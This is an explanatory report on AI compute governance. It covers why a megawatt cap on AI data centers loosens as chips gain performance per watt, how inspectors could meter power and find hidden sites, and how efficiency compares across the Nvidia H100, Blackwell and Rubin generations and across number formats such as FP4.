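# How fixed megawatt caps on AI compute loosen as chips become more energy-efficient

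## What is a megawatt cap on AI compute, and why does it not fix the amount of compute?

A megawatt cap on AI compute limits the electrical power that a party (a country or company) may draw for its AI data centers. It could be one clause of an international agreement to slow AI development. Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialized chips that use a lot of electricity, so limiting electricity also limits AI to some extent. But how much computation a megawatt can power depends on the chips, and chip designers keep making them more efficient. The cap erodes as a party replaces old chips with more efficient ones, because the party can then compute more with the same power. Whether such a cap is worth having depends on how quickly it erodes and whether it erodes at the same speed for every party.

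### Watts, FLOP/s and number formats

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and equals one joule per second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts a 10 MW facility at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip from the US company Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the quantity of other chips that supplies as much compute as one H100. So one H100, with its share of the server around it, uses roughly a kilowatt.

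Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and an EFLOPS is 10^18. FLOP without "per second" counts the operations in a whole job, such as training one model. Because a watt is one joule per second, dividing FLOP/s by watts gives operations per joule. A chip that performs a trillion FLOP/s per watt therefore does a trillion operations with each joule.

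A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to represent each number. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits allows more operations per joule but reduces precision. A figure for performance per watt therefore means little without the number format, which is one reason published estimates for the same chips disagree. Vendors also quote speeds that assume half the numbers in a calculation are zero, which doubles the figure. Dense performance excludes this doubling, so it allows a fairer comparison. US export controls account for the number format by multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length to get total processing performance (TPP).

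### The arithmetic of a cap

Four quantities determine how much compute a party gets under a cap:

compute = facility power ÷ PUE × performance per watt × utilization

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power entering the facility divided by the power reaching the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.0, cooling and power conversion would use no power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition over AI, applies a PUE of 1.14 to eleven large AI data center projects, which leaves about 88 MW for the computers out of every 100 MW entering the facility. Performance per watt in this formula is fleet efficiency, the average over all the chips the party runs, weighted by their power. It normally lags behind frontier efficiency, the performance per watt of the best new chip. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on real work.

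Suppose a party has a cap of 100 MW, a PUE of 1.25 and a utilization of 50%, and it replaces all its chips with ones that have twice the performance per watt.

| | Older chips | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Power at the computing equipment | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Performance per watt | 1 trillion FLOP/s | 2 trillion FLOP/s |
| Peak speed | 80 EFLOPS | 160 EFLOPS |
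| Speed at 50% utilization | 40 EFLOPS | 80 EFLOPS |

The site's meter shows 100 MW in both cases. The round numbers are close to real ones. An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic on roughly a kilowatt, which is a trillion FLOP/s per watt.

A party could also gain compute by improving PUE or utilization, but both have limits. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, so a site that starts at 1.14 gains at most 14% from perfect cooling and power supply. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that training runs already commonly reach around half of the theoretical maximum, so better utilization could at most roughly double their compute. Performance per watt has no such arithmetical ceiling, so it is the most important term to track over many years.

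The amount of compute per megawatt also depends partly on how the operator runs the chips. Baker and colleagues note that as clock speed increases, operations per second rise in proportion while power rises non-linearly. A party with plenty of chips but too few megawatts could presumably run its chips slower and get more operations from each joule, up to the point where leakage (power that a chip loses whether or not it computes) cancels the saving. The cap can therefore loosen somewhat without any new chip design, provided that the party can afford the extra chips.

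### Why negotiators might choose power anyway

Power is easy to meter. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while precise readings for individual chips may require a redesigned server, with a measuring device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. An operator could still cheat with hidden cables or unmetered backup generators, so inspectors would have to look for both. They could also check the meter readings against the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

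Large power use is also hard to hide. A 10 MW facility needs cooling towers or big chiller plants that look odd on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier of satellite images, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that caught every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below. At 1 MW the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100 kW installation fits in a 12-meter container. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Utility records alone are not enough to identify an AI data center, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock. The US has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

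Erosion weakens this second advantage over time. Whether a site is visible depends on its size in megawatts. If chips double in efficiency, a site just under 10 MW holds about 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and it is no easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten warn more generally that hardware progress lets the same compute fit into smaller facilities.

To enforce a limit in FLOP/s, inspectors also need a peak speed for every chip model on the site. They could estimate it by comparison with known chips, or more precisely by stripping a chip layer by layer and scanning it. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors might want to do this because a vendor could collude with the party under inspection, especially if both come from the same country. An agreement between the United States, with its Nvidia chips, and China, with Huawei's Ascend chips, would face this problem. A limit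 in watts avoids it because inspectors don't have to compare the chips' speeds. But since a power reading gives no information about the chip, it also doesn't show when chips improve, so the limit allows more compute as they become more efficient.

### Power in the verification proposals

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly want power readings for other purposes than a cap: to find hidden sites, or to estimate how much computing a known site has done. Baker and colleagues work out the second use in detail. In what they call compute accounting, an inspector estimates the total computing at a site and compares it with the work that the operator has declared. A large gap would point to undeclared work. One of their methods multiplies the power draw at each moment by the chips' energy efficiency at that moment and adds up the results:

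total operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

This calculation applies the cap's equation over time, with measured power in place of permitted power. The second factor, operations per unit of energy, is hard to determine. A chip spends power on the operations themselves, on moving data to and from memory, and on leakage, and the split shifts with the number format, the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature. (When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.) Utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%. Some training software also repeats operations to save memory, so the hardware performs more operations than the model strictly needs. Baker and colleagues think that small error bars may be feasible for any given type of workload. But if an inspector does not know the workload, a power reading might give only a set of possible operation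 counts, such as one for training a model and another for answering users' queries.

How accurately an inspector can convert a power reading into compute also depends on where the meter is. A reading at the chip requires only an estimate of the chip's efficiency. A reading at the facility gate also includes power for cooling, ordinary processors and networking, and the inspector has to subtract each of these with some error. The gate reading is the easiest to take, but it gives the least information about compute. A pure megawatt cap avoids this problem because inspectors can check compliance without converting power into compute. However, even when a party complies, the other side doesn't know how much compute it has.

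Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less hopeful about power readings. They consider it "likely difficult" to tell from power draw what a chip is doing when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. They would also rather track chips than search for data centers, partly because distributed training lets many smaller sites act as one large one. Figures from the research group Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, point the same way. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities of only 15%. (The search for facilities covered only large and visible sites, so the comparison overstates the difference.)

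Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that five of them, including Scher and Thiergart's, use power monitoring to detect hidden capacity. Four of the eight set numerical thresholds, in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s rather than watts.

### Limits in compute

One of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

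Such limits work quite differently from a megawatt cap. The 100 MW fleet in the example above, at 40 EFLOPS, would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. With the newer chips it would take three and a half. The power cap affects how long the run takes, while the draft treaty rules the run out at any speed. (100 MW is thus a very loose cap by the draft treaty's standards.)

Limits on computing speed are more similar to megawatt caps. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's tally. Computing equipment of that speed draws 10 MW at a trillion FLOP/s per watt, and 5 MW at two trillion. As chips become more efficient, the power needed to reach a FLOP/s limit falls, while a megawatt cap allows more compute.

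A compute limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable every year, so they would restrict some AI research too.

Governments have so far also preferred to count compute. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set national allocations of advanced chips, measured in TPP. The rule was never enforced, because the Commerce Department told its officials before the compliance date of May 15, 2025 not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department formally rescinded it in November 2026 with a rule that also uses TPP. Exporters now need a license to supply covered chips to any data center that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets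 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the rule's threshold equals about 750 H100s. That works out to 16,000 TPP per chip, which is a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, or the 1 PFLOPS used in the example. Reaching the threshold takes less than a megawatt, and the power needed will fall as chips improve, even if the rule doesn't change.

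### Megawatts in law

No international agreement or national law in force in late 2026 appears to set a megawatt cap on AI compute. Such a cap is still hypothetical, so any account of its effects has to rely on arithmetic, chip data and comparisons with other kinds of limits.

The nearest thing to a megawatt cap on AI compute is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The bill uses megawatts only to define an AI data center. A site qualifies if its operator develops or runs AI models there at scale, or if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it has either high-power server racks or liquid cooling. The bill sets no megawatt total for the country or for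 any company. The Los Angeles Times, in *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. A House version has been with committees since June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

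The bill's ban on "upgrading" could matter more than its 20 MW figure. The bill does not define the word, but its definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks", so the ban might well stop an operator from replacing old racks with more efficient ones. If so, the moratorium would hold compute at existing sites much closer to constant than a megawatt cap would, because operators under a cap can add compute by making such replacements.

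## How much more compute does the same megawatt buy with each chip generation?

Between 2010 and 2025, the performance per watt of AI hardware grew by roughly 26% to 40% a year, depending on who measured it and how. At those rates, an unchanged megawatt cap allows twice as much compute every two to three years. Nvidia's latest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have roughly kept up this pace in 8-bit arithmetic but fallen well behind in 16-bit arithmetic.

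### Growth up to the H100

Computers were becoming more energy-efficient long before AI chips existed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) write in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 (Koomey's law) and every 2.7 years after that.

The lowest estimate for AI chips is close to the rate since 2000. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) fitted a trend to peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets for 43 chips from 2010 to 2023. Performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years (5th to 95th percentile: 2.7 to 3.3), which is growth of about 26% a year. But the paper measured speed in FP32, a 32-bit format, without the tensor cores that modern chips use to multiply matrices. An H100 runs about 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores than in FP32. The trend leaves out that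 improvement, and Epoch gave no growth rate for 16-bit tensor cores, for which it had only eight chips.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time for energy efficiency at two years. In 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, the H100 reached 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt and Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 trillion. The two-year estimate applies to leading chips and counts only the chip's own power.

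In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) use the measure of power closest to what a megawatt cap would limit. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the power of the whole site, including servers, networking, cooling and power conversion. This ratio grew 1.34x a year (90% confidence interval: 1.25x to 1.43x), doubling about every 2.4 years.

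The gap between 26% and 40% probably comes mostly from the number format and from the choice of leading chips over typical ones. The gap between 40% and 34% may not be real, since 40% lies inside the confidence interval of Pilz and colleagues. If it is real, one likely reason is that the rest of the site improves more slowly than the chips. Pilz and colleagues put the gain from better PUE at less than 5% a year. Their method can't reveal much about the servers and networks, because where an owner had not reported a site's power, they estimated it from the number and type of chips and assumed that chips always take the same share of the computing equipment's power.

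Individual systems can also be far from the fitted line. Colossus, the xAI system that led the ranking in March 2025, was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, but needed about 23 times the power (300 MW versus 13 MW). The leading system's performance per watt therefore a little more than doubled in six years, whereas growth of 1.34x a year would have raised it to almost six times its 2019 level.

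Efficiency also rises in steps. Pilz and colleagues saw a clear improvement each time a new chip became available. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the same pattern in performance per dollar, which was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. A capped party would see little change in compute per megawatt for a year or two, and then a large increase once it could buy the next generation.

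These studies mostly describe Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 and their contemporaries. Epoch AI has since extended its chip dataset to more than 180 accelerators, and in late 2026 its *AI energy use* still put the rate at roughly 40% a year. Looking at the chips themselves is more informative for Blackwell and Rubin.

### From the H100 to Rubin

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. Nvidia sells Blackwell and Rubin chips mainly in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, called the GB200 NVL72 for Blackwell and the Vera Rubin NVL72 for Rubin. *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* (Philpot, 2026) dates the first Rubin deployments to the second half of 2026.

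| Per GPU | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 700 W | about 1,200 W | 1,800 or 2,300 W |
| BF16 speed | 1.0 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit speed | 2.0 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| FP4 speed | none | 10 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
| BF16 per watt | 1.4 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 1.7–2.2 trillion |
| 8-bit per watt | 2.8 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 7.6–9.7 trillion |
| FP4 per watt | none | 8.3 trillion | 15–19 trillion |

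All speeds are dense. The H100 speeds are Epoch's figures from 2023, with the INT8 (8-bit integer) speed used for FP8, and the H100 power figure comes from Ho and colleagues. For Rubin, Nvidia marks the BF16, FP8 and FP4 training speeds as dense. It also advertises 50 PFLOPS of FP4 for inference (running a trained model), but that figure assumes sparsity. For the GB200, Nvidia lists FP4 speeds both with and without sparsity, but appears to list FP8 and BF16 speeds only with sparsity, so the table halves the FP8 and BF16 figures.

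The GB200's chip power is inferred from reported efficiency gains. Gu-log's blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) relays the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that dense FP8 throughput per watt rose by about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and by almost 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. With the speeds in the table, those percentages imply about 1,200 W for a Blackwell GPU and 2,300 W for a Rubin one. Philpot reports the same 2,300 W for Rubin, along with a lower setting of 1,800 W. Nvidia lists only one set of speeds, and a Rubin chip probably can't sustain them at 1,800 W, so the lower per-watt figures, which assume 2,300 W, are safer.

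From the H100 to the GB200, efficiency rose by about 47% in both BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin is 83% to 133% more efficient than the GB200 in 8-bit and FP4, but in BF16 it is between 17% less efficient and 7% more efficient. Nvidia has evidently devoted most of Rubin's extra circuitry to low precision, since a Rubin chip does FP8 more than four times as fast as BF16, while an H100 or GB200 does 8-bit work only twice as fast as BF16.

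In the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin, performance per watt rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 28% to 36% a year, which is in line with the older studies. In BF16, a 16-bit format, it rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6, or 5% to 12% a year. The trends of 34% and 40% a year, both measured in 16-bit arithmetic, would have predicted a factor of 3.2 to 3.8. Those trends did not hold in 16-bit arithmetic, so anyone who applies "40% a year" to a future cap is assuming that developers keep moving to lower precision.

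A chip's speed can also increase much more than its efficiency. A Rubin GPU is four times as fast as an H100 in BF16, but it draws about three times the power. Nvidia claims that Rubin can train certain models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, but a negotiator can't work out from chip counts alone how much more computing a megawatt will support.

Gains are much larger when measured by useful output. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt for early Rubin samples running one language model. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims 30 times the throughput of the GB300, an updated Blackwell rack, on coding tasks. These figures depend on the model, software and response speed as well as the chip.

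### A 100 MW cap with Nvidia hardware

On its Rubin page, Nvidia describes a 100 MW "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, providing 160 EFLOPS in BF16, 700 in FP8 and 1,400 in FP4 for training. Nvidia explains only, in a footnote, that the figures assume "an at-scale AI factory using NVIDIA DSX with MaxLPS". It does not state whether the 100 MW includes cooling.

The count of 40,000 GPUs looks optimistic, because it leaves only 2.5 kW for each GPU and its supporting equipment. According to Philpot, a Vera Rubin rack draws about 190 kW at the lower power setting and 230 kW at the higher one, or 2.6 and 3.2 kW per GPU. Even if no power went to cooling, 100 MW would run only about 38,000 GPUs at the lower setting or 31,000 at the higher one. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes another Rubin system, with 64 GPUs in a rack of about 225 kW. At that power per GPU, 100 MW would run about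 28,000. MaxLPS may fit more chips into the site by holding each below its rated power. The chips would then presumably run below full speed too, but Nvidia's EFLOPS totals are 40,000 times the peak speed of one chip.

The 2.5 kW figure is 1.39 times Rubin's lower chip power. Applying the same ratio to older chips puts them on the same basis, giving about 1 kW for an H100 and about 1.7 kW for a GB200 chip. The H100 result agrees with the 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten use. For Rubin's higher setting, the ratio gives 3.2 kW, the same as the rack figure.

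| 100 MW of | H100 | GB200 | Rubin, Nvidia's count | Rubin at the higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 31,000 |
| BF16 | 99 EFLOPS | 150 EFLOPS | 160 EFLOPS | 125 EFLOPS |
| 8-bit | 198 EFLOPS | 300 EFLOPS | 700 EFLOPS | 550 EFLOPS |
| FP4 | none | 600 EFLOPS | 1,400 EFLOPS | 1,100 EFLOPS |
| Days for 10^26 FLOP in BF16 | 29 | 19 | 18 | 23 |
| Days for 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit | 15 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

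The last two rows show how long the whole site would need for one large training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 operations, and the table assumes 40% utilization, as Pilz and colleagues do. A party that trains in BF16 would cut the run from about four weeks to somewhat under three by replacing its H100s with GB200s. Moving on to Rubin would then either save a day or add four. If the party can train in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), the run falls from two weeks on H100s to four or five days on Rubin. Switching from BF16 on H100s to FP8 on Rubin makes training 5.5 to 7 times as fast on the same 100 MW, though the party could get part of that gain by switching to FP8 on its H100s.

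Real sites hold fewer chips than this. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s at an estimated 300 MW, which is 1.5 kW per chip, or about 67,000 chips per 100 MW. Epoch estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centers. If that share applied to Rubin, 100 MW would run only about 22,000 GPUs at the lower setting, little more than half of Nvidia's count. A lower share reduces the figures in every column of the table, but it doesn't change the ratios between generations unless the newer racks use a different share of their power for GPUs.

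Epoch's figures for the largest sites give a rough check on those ratios. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center in late 2026, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and it describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 draws about that much, it has about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is close to the BF16 density in the GB200 column and more than twice the density of the first Colossus in early 2025. The comparison with the first Colossus is loose, because Epoch ranks sites by the power of their computing equipment while the first Colossus's 300 MW covers the whole facility, but cooling alone can't explain such a large difference.

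### Exempt sites

An agreement would probably exempt small sites, because inspectors could not find or visit all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not propose an exemption, but their 10 MW limit for satellite detection would be an obvious threshold. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s or, at Nvidia's density, 4,000 Rubin GPUs. Those Rubin GPUs are equivalent to about 16,000 H100s in BF16 or 35,000 in FP8. A party that wanted to hide capacity could build several sites just below the threshold, and each would gain about as much compute from switching to Rubin GPUs.

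Negotiators could lower the floor as chips improve. To keep it at 10,000 H100-equivalents with Rubin, they would have to set it at about 6 MW for BF16 or 3 MW for FP8. But sites that small are harder to spot, partly because cooling towers are only economic above 5 to 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. There are also many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Rubin may also make sites harder to find because its racks accept cooling water at 45°C, which Philpot notes allows cooling without chillers in most climates. Chillers are among the equipment that reveals a site.

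When a threshold is set in FLOP/s, more efficient chips let a smaller site reach it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, Anthony Aguirre's proposal *Keep the Future Human* requires a license above 10^18 FLOP/s and bans anything above 10^20. Reaching the license threshold took about 1,000 H100s in BF16, or 1 MW. One Vera Rubin rack exceeds it in FP8. Reaching the ban threshold takes about 100 MW of H100s in BF16 or, at Nvidia's density, 14 MW of Rubin chips in FP8. The US remote-access rule's limit equals about 750 H100s or 86 Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one rack.

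### How long the gains can last

Philpot expects Rubin Ultra, the next step on Nvidia's roadmap, in the second half of 2027, in a 144-GPU rack that draws 600 kW and delivers 15 EFLOPS of FP4, or 25 trillion operations per joule. A Vera Rubin rack delivers 16 to 19 trillion per joule at its advertised inference speed of 3.6 EFLOPS. If the two speeds are comparable (Vera Rubin's assumes sparsity), Rubin Ultra would be about 30% to 60% more efficient after roughly a year. Rubin Ultra has not shipped, and these figures cover only FP4, so they don't show whether BF16 efficiency will start to rise again.

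For the longer run, Ho and colleagues estimated a physical ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all current processors. They modeled the energy of one operation as the sum of two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for switching a transistor. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least a few times 10^-21 joules of heat. Storing bits reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more, and Ho and colleagues allowed a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. They based the number of switches per operation on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of those switch each time, an operation takes 30 switches. They set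 the upper end at 3,000 to allow for control logic and other overhead.

For the wires, they considered voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts (chips now run at roughly 0.7), wire lengths from 12.5 to 190 nanometers per transistor (about 240 now), and capacitance between today's level and a tenth of it. They left out leakage because they calculated it would be negligible in most cases. Then they drew random values from all these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about five in either direction.

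To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Starting from 2023, efficiency would reach the ceiling in about 2039 if it grew 40% a year, 2041 at 34% and 2046 at 26%. A ceiling five times higher or lower would move the 2039 date about five years later or earlier.

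Rubin has used little of this room. It is still 130 to 170 times below the ceiling in BF16 and 240 to 310 times below it in FP4. The FP4 gap is larger than the H100's was by the paper's conversion, probably because real chips gain less from low precision than the square rule implies. Rubin is about 9 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, while the rule implies 16 times.

The ceiling is optimistic for ordinary chips, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, and moving data takes far more energy. In their table of present-day energy use, fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, roughly 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. But they also excluded technologies that might get around the ceiling, such as optical connections, analog computing and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of turning it into heat. These would affect how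 much compute a cap allows only if they became practical for AI at scale.

Efficiency may improve slowly even if the physical limit is far away. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap which forecast that the spacing of transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, that voltage would fall to about 0.6 volts and that wire capacitance per unit length would not fall at all. According to the formula for wires, these changes would make each switch only about 1.7 times more efficient in 15 years, whereas growth of 40% a year would require a factor of more than 150. If the roadmap is right, most further gains have to come from using fewer switches per operation. Some reduction looks possible, because the paper estimates that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a basic multiplier needs. Lower precision also saves switches, but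 a developer that already trains in FP4 can halve the number of bits only twice more.

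## Why do estimates of the gain differ so much for the same chips?

Published estimates of the gain in output per watt from Blackwell to Rubin range from none to thirtyfold. They measure different things, such as peak operations, finished training runs or text served to users, so they mostly don't contradict each other. They also use different Blackwell systems as the baseline, with software tuned to different degrees. A party that uses its megawatts for training probably gains a factor of two at most from switching to Rubin, while one that serves users can gain a factor of two to about ten.

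### Four figures for one step

The two lowest estimates are peak speed divided by rated power, both taken from the chips' specifications, so they don't measure performance on an actual AI model. By this measure, Rubin delivers barely more per watt than the GB200 in BF16 and about twice as much in dense FP8 or FP4.

The origin of the 5.4-fold figure is less clear. Epoch AI attributes it to Nvidia, as a claim about performance per megawatt. The same number appears in the article by Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They compared test results from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, with their own Blackwell benchmarks. The measure was tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per second per megawatt for the model DeepSeek R1. They call the 5.4 a gain over the GB200 in their introduction, but in their detailed comparison it is a gain over the GB300,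 the updated Blackwell system, and it holds only when each user receives 300 tokens per second.

The tenfold figure comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. The post claims that Rubin delivers "up to 10x" the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell on the model Kimi K2, apparently with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. This was probably a projection, because the post seems to date from spring 2026, and in July CoreWeave presented its own test as the first measured performance of Rubin hardware. CoreWeave's test also showed a tenfold gain, but it used DeepSeek R1 and compared Rubin with a GB200 result from 2025.

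### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. Moving a 4-bit number to and from memory also takes about a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one. Chip designers can use the savings to fit in more multipliers.

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) traces the Rubin chip's 3.5-fold gain in FP4 speed over the GB200 to three changes: more processor blocks (224, up from 160), a faster clock (2.38 GHz, up from 1.90) and tensor cores twice as wide. The wider tensor cores help only FP4 and FP8. The other two changes would make BF16 about 1.75 times as fast, and Nvidia's specified gain is 1.6. Since the chip's power rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, BF16 gains almost nothing per watt. Chu and colleagues think Nvidia expects most training and inference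 to move to FP8 and FP4.

The twofold gain therefore counts only if models still work well in those formats. For serving users they evidently do. CoreWeave ran both Rubin and the GB200 in NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, in which each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. (This also means that number format can't explain CoreWeave's tenfold result, because both systems used the same one.)

Coarse rounding is riskier in training, because it can erase the many tiny adjustments by which a model learns. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 mostly in FP8, but the evidence for FP4 comes from smaller runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares FP4 and FP8 training runs of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The FP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the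 run and ended about 1.5% higher. The two models did about equally well on most tests. Nvidia's recipe keeps some sensitive layers in BF16, so the FP4 run was not purely FP4.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared matched BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 runs on models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters. In one set of runs, Nvidia's recipe gave a loss about 0.94% above BF16. Adding a correction for extreme values cut the gap to 0.59%. The gap was 0.85% with this correction but without two older techniques: rounding up or down at random, so that errors average out, and mixing numbers together, so that no single extreme value dominates its group.

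*TetraJet-v2* (2025) reports results for smaller models, with 70 to 370 million parameters, trained on 52 to 212 billion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) covers medium-scale models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of a frontier run of 10^26. FP4 training at the frontier looks plausible, but these experiments don't prove it. A developer would also lose part of the speed gain to the extra training needed to close a 1% gap in loss.

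If FP4 training works at scale, a cap will loosen without new hardware. Rubin's peak speed in FP4 is twice its peak speed in FP8, so a party that already owns Rubin chips could nearly double its training speed by changing its software.

Nvidia also advertises a fivefold gain in FP4 speed, but it gets that figure by comparing Rubin's sparse inference speed with the GB200's dense speed. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt that Rubin's new method of skipping zeros will work well. Ibarra and colleagues add that Nvidia has published no accuracy data for the method and that CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used it.

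### Serving users: why the gain depends on speed

Neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth improved tenfold per watt. Rubin's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, is 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Blackwell. That is 2.75 times as much per chip, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much per watt as the GB200. The larger gains come from how a chip shares its time among users.

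A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory. Operators save time by batching requests, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for every user in the batch. But the chips must also fetch a record of each user's conversation so far, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer for the next token.

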